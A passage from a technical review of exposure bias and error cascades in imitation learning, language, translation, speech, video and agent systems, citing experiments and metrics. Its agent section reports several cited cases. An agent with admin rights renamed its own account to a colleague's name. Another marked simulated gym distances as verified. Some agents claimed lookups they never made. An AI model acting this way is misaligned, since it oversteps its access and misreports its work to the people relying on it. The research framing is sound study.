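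How much history helps or hurts depends on what the current input lacks. In the 2021 CARLA tests, a policy that saw one frame plus the car's speed completed 42.7% of trips, and one that also read earlier frames completed 33.0%. When Wen and colleagues withheld the speed, the single-frame policy completed 9.2% and the history policy 25.7%. Earlier frames were now the only way to estimate speed, and that benefit outweighed the harm from copying. History also raised the reward in five of six cases in the 2020 robot tasks. A policy can therefore have a serious copycat problem and still beat one that reads no history, which makes the problem easy to miss.

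Removing the history doesn't always remove the shortcut. A speed reading of zero suggests that the driver was braking a moment ago, so a driving policy can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers call this the inertia problem.

### Causal confusion

Copying the previous action is one form of causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. That rule predicts the recorded actions well because drivers usually keep braking for a while once they start. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network following this rule never starts braking. With the dashboard masked, the network would have to learn when to brake from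 the pedestrians and cars ahead.

The driver's earlier decision to brake causes both the light and the continued braking, which makes it what statisticians call a confounder. Recordings alone generally cannot show which of two correlated things causes the other, but an experiment can. If someone switched the light on by hand, a human driver would not brake.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately created the problem in several standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the inputs. In the video game Pong, they printed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. The network that saw the number predicted held-out recordings better than a network trained on the plain screen, but scored worse when it played. Across the reported tasks, imitators that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed completely.

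Some researchers question whether causal confusion is the right diagnosis. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) instead traces several classic failures of imitation to exposure bias, which it calls covariate shift caused by feedback. The two accounts overlap a good deal. The brake light becomes an unreliable guide only when the inputs change, and the change does more damage because the network relies on the light.

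They differ, however, on whether more data would help. If the problem is that demonstrations cover too few situations, more varied demonstrations should help. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a component of a robot controller that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its input. Copying is then the exact solution to the training problem, and no amount of data removes it. The paper calls this family of failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, and notes that each known instance has so far needed either its own fix or resource-intensive consultation with the expert during operation.

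### When a model's own choices count as evidence

In the traffic light example, the picture contains the information needed for the right action, but the copycat doesn't use it. A model can also go wrong when the information is missing, even if it predicts the expert as well as possible. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how this happens, using a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert but never sees where the prize is.

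Before the expert chooses, the model should give each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert then opens box 1, the prize must be there, because the expert knew. Now suppose the model plays the game itself. It picks a box at random, as its own probabilities recommend, and suppose this is again box 1. The choice reveals nothing about the prize, so the probability of winning is still 1/2. But a sequence model computes its next prediction from the same formula in both cases, and that formula gives certainty:

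$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The notation "do" marks an action that someone set from outside, without the knowledge that normally guides it. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion. To avoid it, a model must draw conclusions from the effects of its actions but none from the fact that it chose them. Writing $h$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $r$ for its result, the two calculations are

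$$P(h \mid a, r) \propto P(r \mid a, h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(h), \qquad P(h \mid \text{do}(a), r) \propto P(r \mid a, h)\,P(h).$$

The extra factor $P(a \mid h)$ can outweigh contrary evidence. In a second example, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any one other machine, by 3. But the model also treats its own pick as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by 6, so they double despite the loss.

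After one loss on machine 3, the probability that it is the best machine should fall from 20% to about 8%, but the model's estimate rises to 33%. After five losses in a row on that machine, the correct probability is about 0.1% and the model's estimate is 89%. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with the calculation that treats the model's actions as evidence, and three with the corrected calculation. Two of the first three runs settled mainly on a wrong machine, and one of these chose the same losing machine 19 times out of 20. All three runs with the corrected calculation ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

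The model in this example has learned the expert's distribution exactly, so more recordings would not help. The length-independent guarantee from the previous section doesn't cover this case, because the expert acts on information the model lacks. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes a similar "latching effect", in which imitators trained only on recordings lock on to their early random choices. The effect was very sensitive to the details of the problem, which makes it hard to predict.

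*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its next input then states that Maxwell is the author. Such a statement is decent evidence in human writing, since people who name an author usually know the name, but here it is only the model's own guess. Treating the guess as evidence can cause errors when the text is about something real, though not in a short story, where the author can be whoever the text says. Measurements are needed to find out how often current language models continue their own errors.

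Ortega and colleagues also state the argument's limits. If nothing relevant is hidden from the model, treating its actions as evidence does no harm, and if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, the harm is small. They show that when the problem does arise, an expert can correct it during training by supplying the right action after each of the model's own choices. Correcting it from recordings alone was still an open problem when they wrote.

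In recordings of human driving, recent braking can be a real sign of danger, because the driver may have braked for a child the camera can't see. It is therefore sensible for a driving policy to learn this pattern. But if the policy later brakes by mistake, it can mistake its own braking for evidence of a hidden hazard and keep braking.

### Do long action chunks prevent copying?

In recent robotics experiments, policies with no special protection against copying did not fail as badly as earlier reports suggested they would. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three simulated tasks that are impossible without memory. In one, a robot arm enters the password 1112134 on a grid of buttons that change places in every trial, so it must keep track of how many it has pressed. The policies received a plain series of past camera frames and predicted 50 actions at a time. They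 still performed far worse than a policy that received the true state of the task.

To find out why, Sobol Mark and colleagues compared policies that predicted chunks of 50 actions with policies that predicted chunks of 10. They trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed from each policy's internal features. The classifier worked well for both chunk lengths on the expert's recordings. On the policies' own runs, its error rose by a factor of 2.9 with long chunks and 7.2 with short ones, which left its accuracy close to chance. Short chunks also sharply reduced the success of the policy that used history, but made little difference to the policy that received the true state. A policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better than one trained to predict 10, even when it executed only 10 before getting a new observation. So at least part of the benefit comes from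 training the policy to predict long chunks, separately from any stability gained by committing to several actions.

Simple arithmetic suggests why longer predictions would discourage copying. Suppose an arm reaches a drawer handle and must switch from reaching to pulling. A policy that predicts one action at a time and copies the last one is wrong once per switch. If it predicts $k$ actions at a time, every chunk that begins shortly before the switch also contains errors. The wrong fractions of these chunks add up to $(k+1)/2$ per switch, which is 25.5 for $k = 50$. A policy that uses the approaching handle to predict the switch can avoid these errors. The argument works only for changes that the policy can foresee. The frames before a traffic light turns green don't show exactly when it will change, so every policy makes similar errors in chunks that start earlier, and longer chunks may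 help much less.

Predicting one action several steps ahead may work as well as predicting a whole chunk. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested policies that choose one action at every step from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks, these delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for ordinary single-step policies. Training on chunks gave no meaningful advantage over training on one delayed action. They argue that delay helps partly because an older observation contains less of the policy's own accumulated error. Chunking still did better on a difficult tool-hanging task, succeeding 75.2% of the time compared with 51.6% for the delayed policy. None of these policies took a history as input, however, so the comparison is only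 indirect evidence about copying.

Even with long chunks, adding history did not improve average performance on real robots. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested four tasks, again with chunks of 50, and the plain history policy averaged 12.8%, slightly below the 14.4% for a policy given only the current observation. Results were worse with history in two of the tasks and better in the other two. In a marshmallow-moving task, the history policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

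Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations include very few of them. In one test, they trained the password policy to predict the true number of buttons pressed as well as the actions. This improved its count on unseen recordings, but on its own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of buttons it pressed correctly fell from 56% to 19%. The extra training had apparently taught the network to infer the count from clues that only the expert's histories contained.

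Robot policies can also rely too little on their past. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies often failed to learn how future actions depend on past ones. They improved results by training policies to predict past actions along with future ones. But *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this does not always produce a good policy, and that some of the benefit came from freezing the part of the network that processes images. Sobol Mark and colleagues, however, found that freezing it lowered the password score from 55.5% to 43.5%. Results in this area seem to depend heavily on the architecture and the task.

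The evidence on whether more data helps is just as mixed. When Sobol Mark and colleagues added demonstrations to a task that involved swapping mugs, the history policy first got worse, then caught up with their own method, which shows the policy only a few key moments from the past. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained on an endless stream of new simulated demonstrations, which rules out overfitting. History still lowered the prediction error and could still make the robot perform worse. They consider both copying and a general sensitivity to unfamiliar histories as explanations, and leave the question open. The results may differ because the mug demonstrations came from five people with different habits, while the simulated ones followed a deliberately narrow range of paths, so even an unlimited number of them may include few histories that resemble the imitator's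 own.

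## What do error cascades look like in text, speech, video and agent runs?

### Repetition loops

In the best-known error cascade in text, a language model gets stuck repeating the same sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 Large (2019) on Wikipedia text. When it continued a passage about a crater using greedy decoding, it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then repeated that sentence many times. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the human-written training text repeat the one before.

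To see why, Xu and colleagues fed the model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it gave to each word. They compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies kept raising the average probability until it levelled off. The probability rose even for strings of random words, but it rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding produces.

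Copying from the context usually helps a model predict text. Names and set phrases recur throughout a long article, so the model lowers its training loss by predicting that the words that followed a phrase earlier will follow it again. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model extends this shortcut to whole sentences.

Their experiment explains why a loop persists, but not how it starts. It also provides little evidence about exposure bias, because the repeated sentences came from books, Wikipedia and a random generator. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, had already tried to determine the role of exposure bias in GPT-2's loops. They had the model continue web articles from the first 50 tokens. About 93% of the continuations fell into loops under greedy decoding, compared with fewer than 1% when the model sampled from its predicted probabilities.

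Chiang and Chen reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, the model must make mistakes before a loop begins, and the mistakes must be large enough to put the network into internal states that real text doesn't produce. To test the first condition, they took 50 generated passages, cut each off just before its loop, and compared it with the real article. They could pick out the generated one 78% of the time. To test the second, they counted how many internal states from real text lay close to those from generated text. The count fell steeply as text generated by greedy decoding got longer, but only slightly for sampled text. Just before a loop, the count kept falling when they compared the generated text with articles the model had never seen, but briefly shot up when they compared it with the model's training data.

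They concluded that exposure bias is "likely to be partly" the cause, which seems about right. Both conditions would have to hold if exposure bias were responsible, but they could also hold if it weren't. Greedy decoding might produce both dull, unnatural text and loops for the same reason. GPT-2 also conditions on its own output when sampling, and it hardly ever loops then, so conditioning on its own output is clearly not enough to make it loop.

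### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became rarer as developers trained larger models on better data, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. The loops largely disappear at higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, and most providers recommend sampling with enough randomness to avoid them.

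With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's worked solutions, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. In one problem about pairing letters into words, the student kept restating how a two-letter word is formed. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher everything the student had written up to the final loop, and the teacher, also decoding greedily, made substantial progress. The student's text was therefore still usable, but the student had not learned how to continue from it. This is only one example, but giving the text to an expert model is the right way to test whether it is still usable.

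A small artificial task shows how such a failure can begin. A walker leaves a start point, reaches a hub and must choose among five branches, one of which leads to the goal. In the training data, the walker takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner that always takes the most probable action would walk straight to the goal.

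Now suppose the learner can't work out which branch is correct. The best it can do is divide the 0.7 evenly, which gives each branch 0.14. Jumping back still has probability 0.3, so greedy decoding jumps back, returns to the hub, and jumps back again. With $n$ branches and a probability $p$ of jumping back, this happens whenever

$$\frac{1-p}{n} < p.$$

Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer on such walks, and it behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random.

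The model first jumps back after an ordinary history. It then keeps making the same mistake because it keeps returning to the same place, and this would happen even if it had no memory of earlier visits. More randomness gets the model out of the loop but doesn't teach it which branch is right. In a version of the task where the training walks also explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

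A second version made all five branches equally likely, so there was nothing hard to learn. The trained model still tended to favour the same branch on each visit. Some of this preference must come from the network itself rather than from reading its earlier choices, because the second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive pairs of visits, and greedy decoding never picks the second-ranked branch.

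The model's own history mattered more once a loop was under way. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that looped forever. This hardly changed the model's behaviour at the start of a walk, but as a loop went on, the probability of jumping back climbed towards 1. Real reasoning models also become more confident as they repeat themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces loops to points where the reasoning is stuck. The loops often follow a reflective phrase, and the model's attention becomes abnormally concentrated shortly before the repetition begins.

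In these models, then, exposure bias is one cause among several, and it probably does more to keep loops going than to start them.

### Fluent translations of something else

A translation system can produce a fluent sentence unrelated to its source. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on medical text only and tested it on law, computing, film subtitles and the Koran. Given a line from the Koran that warns against listening to those who deny the truth, the system wrote "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" is a reasonable start, but the rest is what tends to follow those words in a medicine leaflet.

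Two native German speakers who had studied in bilingual programmes rated 33–35% of translations outside the medical domain as hallucinations, compared with 1–2% of medical translations. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

To find the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich gave the system wrong translations. They paired each source sentence with a random sentence of the right length from the medical test set, and compared the probabilities the system gave to the words of the random sentence and to those of the correct translation. Outside the medical domain, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable. By then the source sentence had little influence, so it did little to correct a bad start. On medical text, the first words of the correct translation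 had a much larger advantage, which made a bad start unlikely.

This is the overreliance on history described in the first section. It implies, surprisingly, that beam search should sometimes make the problem worse. Beam search can keep a bad opening that greedy decoding would have discarded. The model then assigns high probability to the opening's familiar continuation, so the candidate's score catches up with that of the correct translation. The table gives the share of hallucinations outside the medical domain for the better of two baseline systems, before and after a further round of training on its own translations.

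| Candidates kept | Baseline | After training on its own translations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

During the extra training, the system generated four candidate translations of each sentence and learned to make the better ones more probable. Hallucinations fell at every setting, and the gap in probability between correct and random translations widened.

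This is stronger evidence than the GPT-2 study provides, because Wang and Sennrich changed the training and the failure became less common. But the new training also rewards the quality of whole sentences, so the improvement may not come only from reducing exposure bias. Most hallucinations also remained. Wang and Sennrich call exposure bias "partially to blame", and the change of domain clearly accounts for much of the rest. Their rates describe systems trained on narrow collections of text in 2020, so we shouldn't expect a current general-purpose model to hallucinate in a third of its output.

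### False claims in defence of false claims

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly said no, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685. When they asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on three sets of 500 questions that a model is unlikely to get right in a single step. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began their answers with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%. The models also gave justifications for their wrong answers. When they judged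 the claims in those justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

A wrong first word led the models to write things they could have identified as wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to stay consistent with their context, even when it contains their own mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar account, in which false text in the context strengthens the model's learned association with a related false answer.

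The model may also treat its own guess as evidence, as in the prize game in the previous section. People who write "No, it isn't prime" usually follow it with a real factor, so a model that has guessed "No" then names a factor.

These explanations are all plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Any justification of a wrong answer to these questions has to contain something false, so the false claims alone are not surprising. The separate questions were also easier, because checking whether 13 divides a number takes less work than finding a divisor. People argue for mistaken answers too, and a model could have learned to do the same from ordinary text without any mismatch between training and use. Exposure bias is therefore still a conjectured explanation for snowballing.

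The figures also come from 2023 models that answered first and explained afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues told the same models to think step by step, all the errors on senators disappeared, and error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Current reasoning models work this way without being told, which removes the most obvious trigger, although a false step in the working can still cause errors in later steps. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a claim that it could recognise as false. More randomness in sampling didn't help. Later experiments planted errors in a model's context, which tests the effect of the history much more directly.

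### Speech that loses its place

A text-to-speech system has to keep track of where it is in the text. Tacotron, an influential 2017 system, generates sound a few short slices at a time, and at each step an attention mechanism selects which letters to read. When the attention goes wrong, the speech skips, repeats or garbles words.

Mu, Yang and Dong (2021), in *Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning*, attribute skipped and repeated words to the kind of attention Tacotron uses, which picks letters by their content. In "the dog chased the cat", for example, the mechanism may jump from the first "the" to the second because they look alike, and the listener hears only "the cat". If it jumps back, the listener hears part of the sentence twice.

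Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Forward-Backward Decoding for Regularizing End-to-End TTS*, blame exposure bias instead. They argue that a tiny early mistake grows as the system generates speech from its own earlier output, especially in long sentences and ones unlike the training data. Their baseline was a version of Tacotron 2, whose attention mechanism also takes into account where it attended at earlier steps. On 100 difficult sentences, full of abbreviations, numbers and repeated words, 4.5% of the test cases still contained a word that listeners couldn't understand.

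Zheng and colleagues then trained a second decoder that produced each utterance from the last slice to the first, and penalised differences between the two decoders' internal states. They needed the backward decoder only during training. The share of cases with an unintelligible word fell to 0.5%.

This is a large improvement, but it's weak evidence about the cause. In the published equations, both decoders still read recorded sound during training, so the forward decoder is never trained on its own mistakes. It may simply have learned to plan further ahead. Replacing letters with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, also cut the baseline's failures from 4.5% to 3.2%, which suggests that some of them were pronunciation problems. With phonemes, the backward decoder reduced failures only to 1.6%.

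Systems such as FastSpeech avoid the problem differently, by assigning each unit of text a number of slices and generating all the slices in parallel. Such a system doesn't have to keep track of its place in the text or read its earlier output, so its success can't show which of the two caused the errors. Exposure bias is one of at least two serious candidates for speech, and neither study separates them.

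### Drift in generated video

Autoregressive video generators extend a clip a few frames at a time. Over a long clip, colours can become too strong, fine texture can smear, and a person's face can slowly turn into someone else's. This drift has no obvious starting point, unlike a repeated sentence in text, because each frame looks fine beside the one before it.

If every video frame were 0.1% more saturated than the last, nobody would notice the difference between neighbouring frames, but at 24 frames a second the saturation would double in 29 seconds. This is the same kind of growth as in the earlier steering example, where each step multiplied the deviation by slightly more than 1.

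Exposure bias is a natural explanation for drifting colour and texture. A model trained only to continue clean footage has not learned that a slight tint in the previous frames can be its own error, so it preserves the tint as part of the scene. Changes of identity may have another cause. Many generators read only a limited number of recent frames. If a character turns away for long enough, the last clear view of the face drops out of the history, and even an ideal model with the same limit would have to invent a new face.

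A generated video may get worse over time because of errors in the model's own earlier frames, or because the scene has become harder to continue. A fair test would start the generator from a late stretch of a long real recording. If it continued cleanly from there but not from its own footage of the same length, the generated frames would be the cause.

### Agents that build on their own mistakes

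An agent built on a language model uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Its mistakes can end up in files, databases and messages to other people, as well as in its own text.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find some code. The agent, which had administrator rights, opened the user settings, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and sent its question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied any code or changed the account name back.

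Failures in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business mentioned earlier, are similar. Runs derailed when a model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop. A wrong belief about a delivery is especially troublesome because the agent's later decisions about stock can all depend on it.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, which worked mostly on questions that require searching the web or running code. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through. Of all 95 runs, 42% began to go wrong with a bad decision made on adequate information, and 26% with a fabrication, such as a false claim to have looked something up.

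In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. One agent, whose job was to verify distances to gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, annotated the runs by reading each one from beginning to end and filling in a form. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how closely human annotators would agree with it, but they compared its answers with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The questions differed somewhat, so perfect agreement wasn't to be expected.

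The early onset also needs some caution. Annotators were asked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which pushes their answers towards the start of the run. Knowing that a run failed may also lead them to find warning signs that were hard to recognise at the time. Some failures had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In 55% of the 29 runs from one system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

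The study can't show whether the agents ignored evidence because they trusted their own earlier output too much. Wrong beliefs often passed from one agent to another, so the agent that relied on a mistake wasn't always the one that made it. The agents might also be poor at noticing contradictions, no matter who wrote the earlier text.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted failures from more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots into seven categories, one of which is the accumulation of earlier errors. In a typical database case, an agent builds a table without excluding deleted records, then uses that table for every later analysis, so all the totals are too high. Planning errors and memory problems, such as losing track of an instruction, were more prominent overall. The categories overlap, though, because a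 bad plan causes most of its harm through the steps that follow from it.

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to count cascades separately. Their benchmark contains 68 data-analysis tasks with an average of 33 requests each, and many requests build on results from much earlier in the session. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48% of answers correct. Across models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task.

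The study counts a failure as a cascade error when an agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. Cascade errors, memory errors and errors in keeping track of the analysis together made up from 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6, an open model). Cascades were the largest of the three groups. If that holds for each model, they make up at least a third of these shares, or about 17% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23% of Kimi's. OpenAI's coding agent Codex assigned the labels, and people who labelled a sample without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it in about 82% of cases.

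By this definition, a cascade can happen without exposure bias. If an answer depends on 20 independent earlier results, each correct 97% of the time, the $p^n$ formula gives a 54% chance that all 20 are correct, even if the agent's earlier mistakes don't make it more likely to err again. A careful human analyst who trusted the same table would get the same wrong total. Later requests are also harder because more of them ask the agent to change an assumption or go back to an earlier version of the analysis, so cascades can't explain the whole fall in accuracy.

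Agents can check their earlier work, but those in LongDS-Bench did so less over time. They took about four fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. Chat assistants can similarly carry mistakes from one reply to the next.

Xu, Lu and colleagues also tried clearing GPT-5.4's variables and intermediate results partway through a task, while leaving it the record of the conversation. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks where the model had done badly without the reset, and fell a lot on tasks where it had done well. They suggest that the reset removes errors in the first case and useful work in the second. Some of this pattern would appear even if resets did nothing, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores without a reset. A task whose score was unusually low or high by luck will tend to score closer to its average on any second attempt. Repeating the runs without a reset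 would show how much of the gain is due to luck.

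## How large is exposure bias, and do models recover from their slips?

Loops, hallucinated translations and failed agent runs can all have several causes, so we can't use them to measure how much harm exposure bias does on its own. A more direct test is to give the same model a correct history, then one it wrote itself, and compare what it does next. Two groups of researchers did this with text. One found a loss of 1–2% that didn't grow with the length of the history, while the other found that errors accumulated faster than the text got longer.

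### Real and self-written prefixes

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), the final version of the 2019 draft mentioned in the first section, He, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 words of an article it had not seen, then a prefix of 20 to 100 words, and had it write 20 more. The prefix came either from the article or from the model itself. If exposure bias does serious harm, the new words should be clearly better after a prefix from the article, and the advantage should grow as the prefix gets longer.

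Their first metric, EB-M, takes a standard score $f$ for generated text and computes

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{f(\text{continuations of real prefixes})}{f(\text{continuations of the model's own prefixes})}.$$

A value of 1.02 means the text scores 2% better after a real prefix. The scores included BLEU, which compares the new words with 10,000 real passages, and several measures of diversity.

The second metric, EB-C, is based on how far the model's next-word probabilities are from the true ones. It is the average distance after prefixes the model wrote itself, divided by the average distance after real prefixes. Since nobody knows the true probabilities for Wikipedia text, He and colleagues treated a 16-layer model's probabilities as the true ones and trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from the larger model.

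| Measure | 20-word prefix | 60-word prefix | 100-word prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own prefix, EB-M (BLEU) | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Own prefix, EB-M (a diversity score) | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| Own prefix, EB-C | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled real prefix, EB-M (BLEU) | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Shuffled real prefix, EB-C | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

Prefixes the model wrote itself cause a much smaller loss than real prefixes with their words shuffled. Only the diversity score rises steadily with length, and it rises by less than one percentage point. The rise is probably more than noise, because each figure averages ten runs.

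Human ratings agreed. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the quality of the new text at 3.61 after real 60-word prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own. Ratings of how well it fitted the context differed more, at 3.93 and 3.80, but the gap was about the same for 20-word prefixes. The gap may also arise because the model's own prefixes are more muddled and so harder to continue consistently.

EB-M tests whether 20 words resemble Wikipedia text, but not whether they follow from what came before, a limitation He and colleagues acknowledge. A model that ignored its history would score exactly 1. This limitation is one reason shuffling a 20-word prefix nearly doubles the error on the next word but lowers BLEU by only about 6%.

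The design also works badly for tasks with only a few acceptable answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it did yesterday, and the reference answer is "I watched a movie." A model that receives "I watched" has a good chance of completing the reference. A model that has written "I went" can finish with "to school", which is a good answer but gets a low score. A fair comparison would need a new reference answer for each beginning the model writes.

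### Recovery from scrambled text

He and colleagues suggest that the loss was so small because models have a self-recovery ability that counteracts exposure bias. In one example, they shuffled the words of an article about the Australian air force officer Frank Headlam, and the model then wrote fairly normal sentences about Headlam and a wing of aircraft. Even after a string of random words, its output had some of the structure of English.

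They then measured recovery by letting the model write for a while after a damaged prefix before scoring its next 20 words. The loss shrank as this gap grew, both for shuffled prefixes and for prefixes with random words in place of 30% of the originals. In the two-state chain described earlier, this corresponds to a recovery rate clearly above zero.

But shuffled text is easy for a model to recognise as damaged, while a fluent false statement shows no sign of error. In these experiments, models mainly recover their style. A model that gives the wrong birth year in a biography may later compute the wrong age in flawless prose. We can therefore learn little from these results about recovery from factual or logical errors.

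In the earlier draft, He and colleagues gave another reason to expect a small effect. Suppose a language consists of the strings AA, AB, BA and BB, all equally likely, and a model's probabilities for the second letter are off by 0.4 after A and exactly right after B. If the model starts with A 90% of the time, its average error is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ on real histories but $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ on its own, so EB-C is 1.8. They argued that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that writes A too often has probably seen A often and so should also be good at continuing from it.

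This argument is persuasive for short, common histories. It is weaker for long ones, since a 500-word passage is almost certainly new even if every phrase in it is familiar. It also depends on the model sampling from its probabilities, because greedy decoding can produce A every time even when A is only slightly more probable.

### Is it just ordinary generalisation?

Schmidt objected to how researchers had tested remedies for exposure bias. They had mainly checked whether a remedy raised the probability that a model gives to held-out text. Almost anything that helps a model generalise can raise this probability, including methods that have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. So an improvement after training on altered histories doesn't establish that exposure bias was the problem.

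On Schmidt's account, exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by some standard other than likelihood that researchers rarely state. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly under teacher forcing, and would then have no exposure bias at all. He and colleagues make a related point with a short derivation:

$$\arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y)\right] = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right].$$

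The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here $y$ is a whole sequence, and $p_\theta(y)$ is the distribution the model samples from in free running. Teacher forcing therefore already has the right objective, and any harm comes from not fully achieving it.

As Schmidt points out, held-out likelihood doesn't distinguish between sensible sentences and gibberish if neither appears in the held-out text. Probability assigned to either lowers the score equally, so two models could have the same likelihood even though one writes much more gibberish. To show an effect separate from ordinary generalisation, researchers would have to hold the likelihood fixed and change only the histories the models condition on.

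### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues came close to doing that. They used the per-step error defined in the first section, which is the KL divergence between an oracle's next-token distribution and the model's. Writing $\text{KL}(h)$ for this error after history $h$, the accumulated regret over $l$ tokens is

$$R(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\,t}_{\text{model}}}\left[\text{KL}(h)\right],$$

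and the baseline is the same sum over reference histories,

$$l\,e(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}}\left[\text{KL}(h)\right].$$

The excess accumulated error is the difference as a share of the baseline:

$$\text{excess}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,e(l)}{l\,e(l)}.$$

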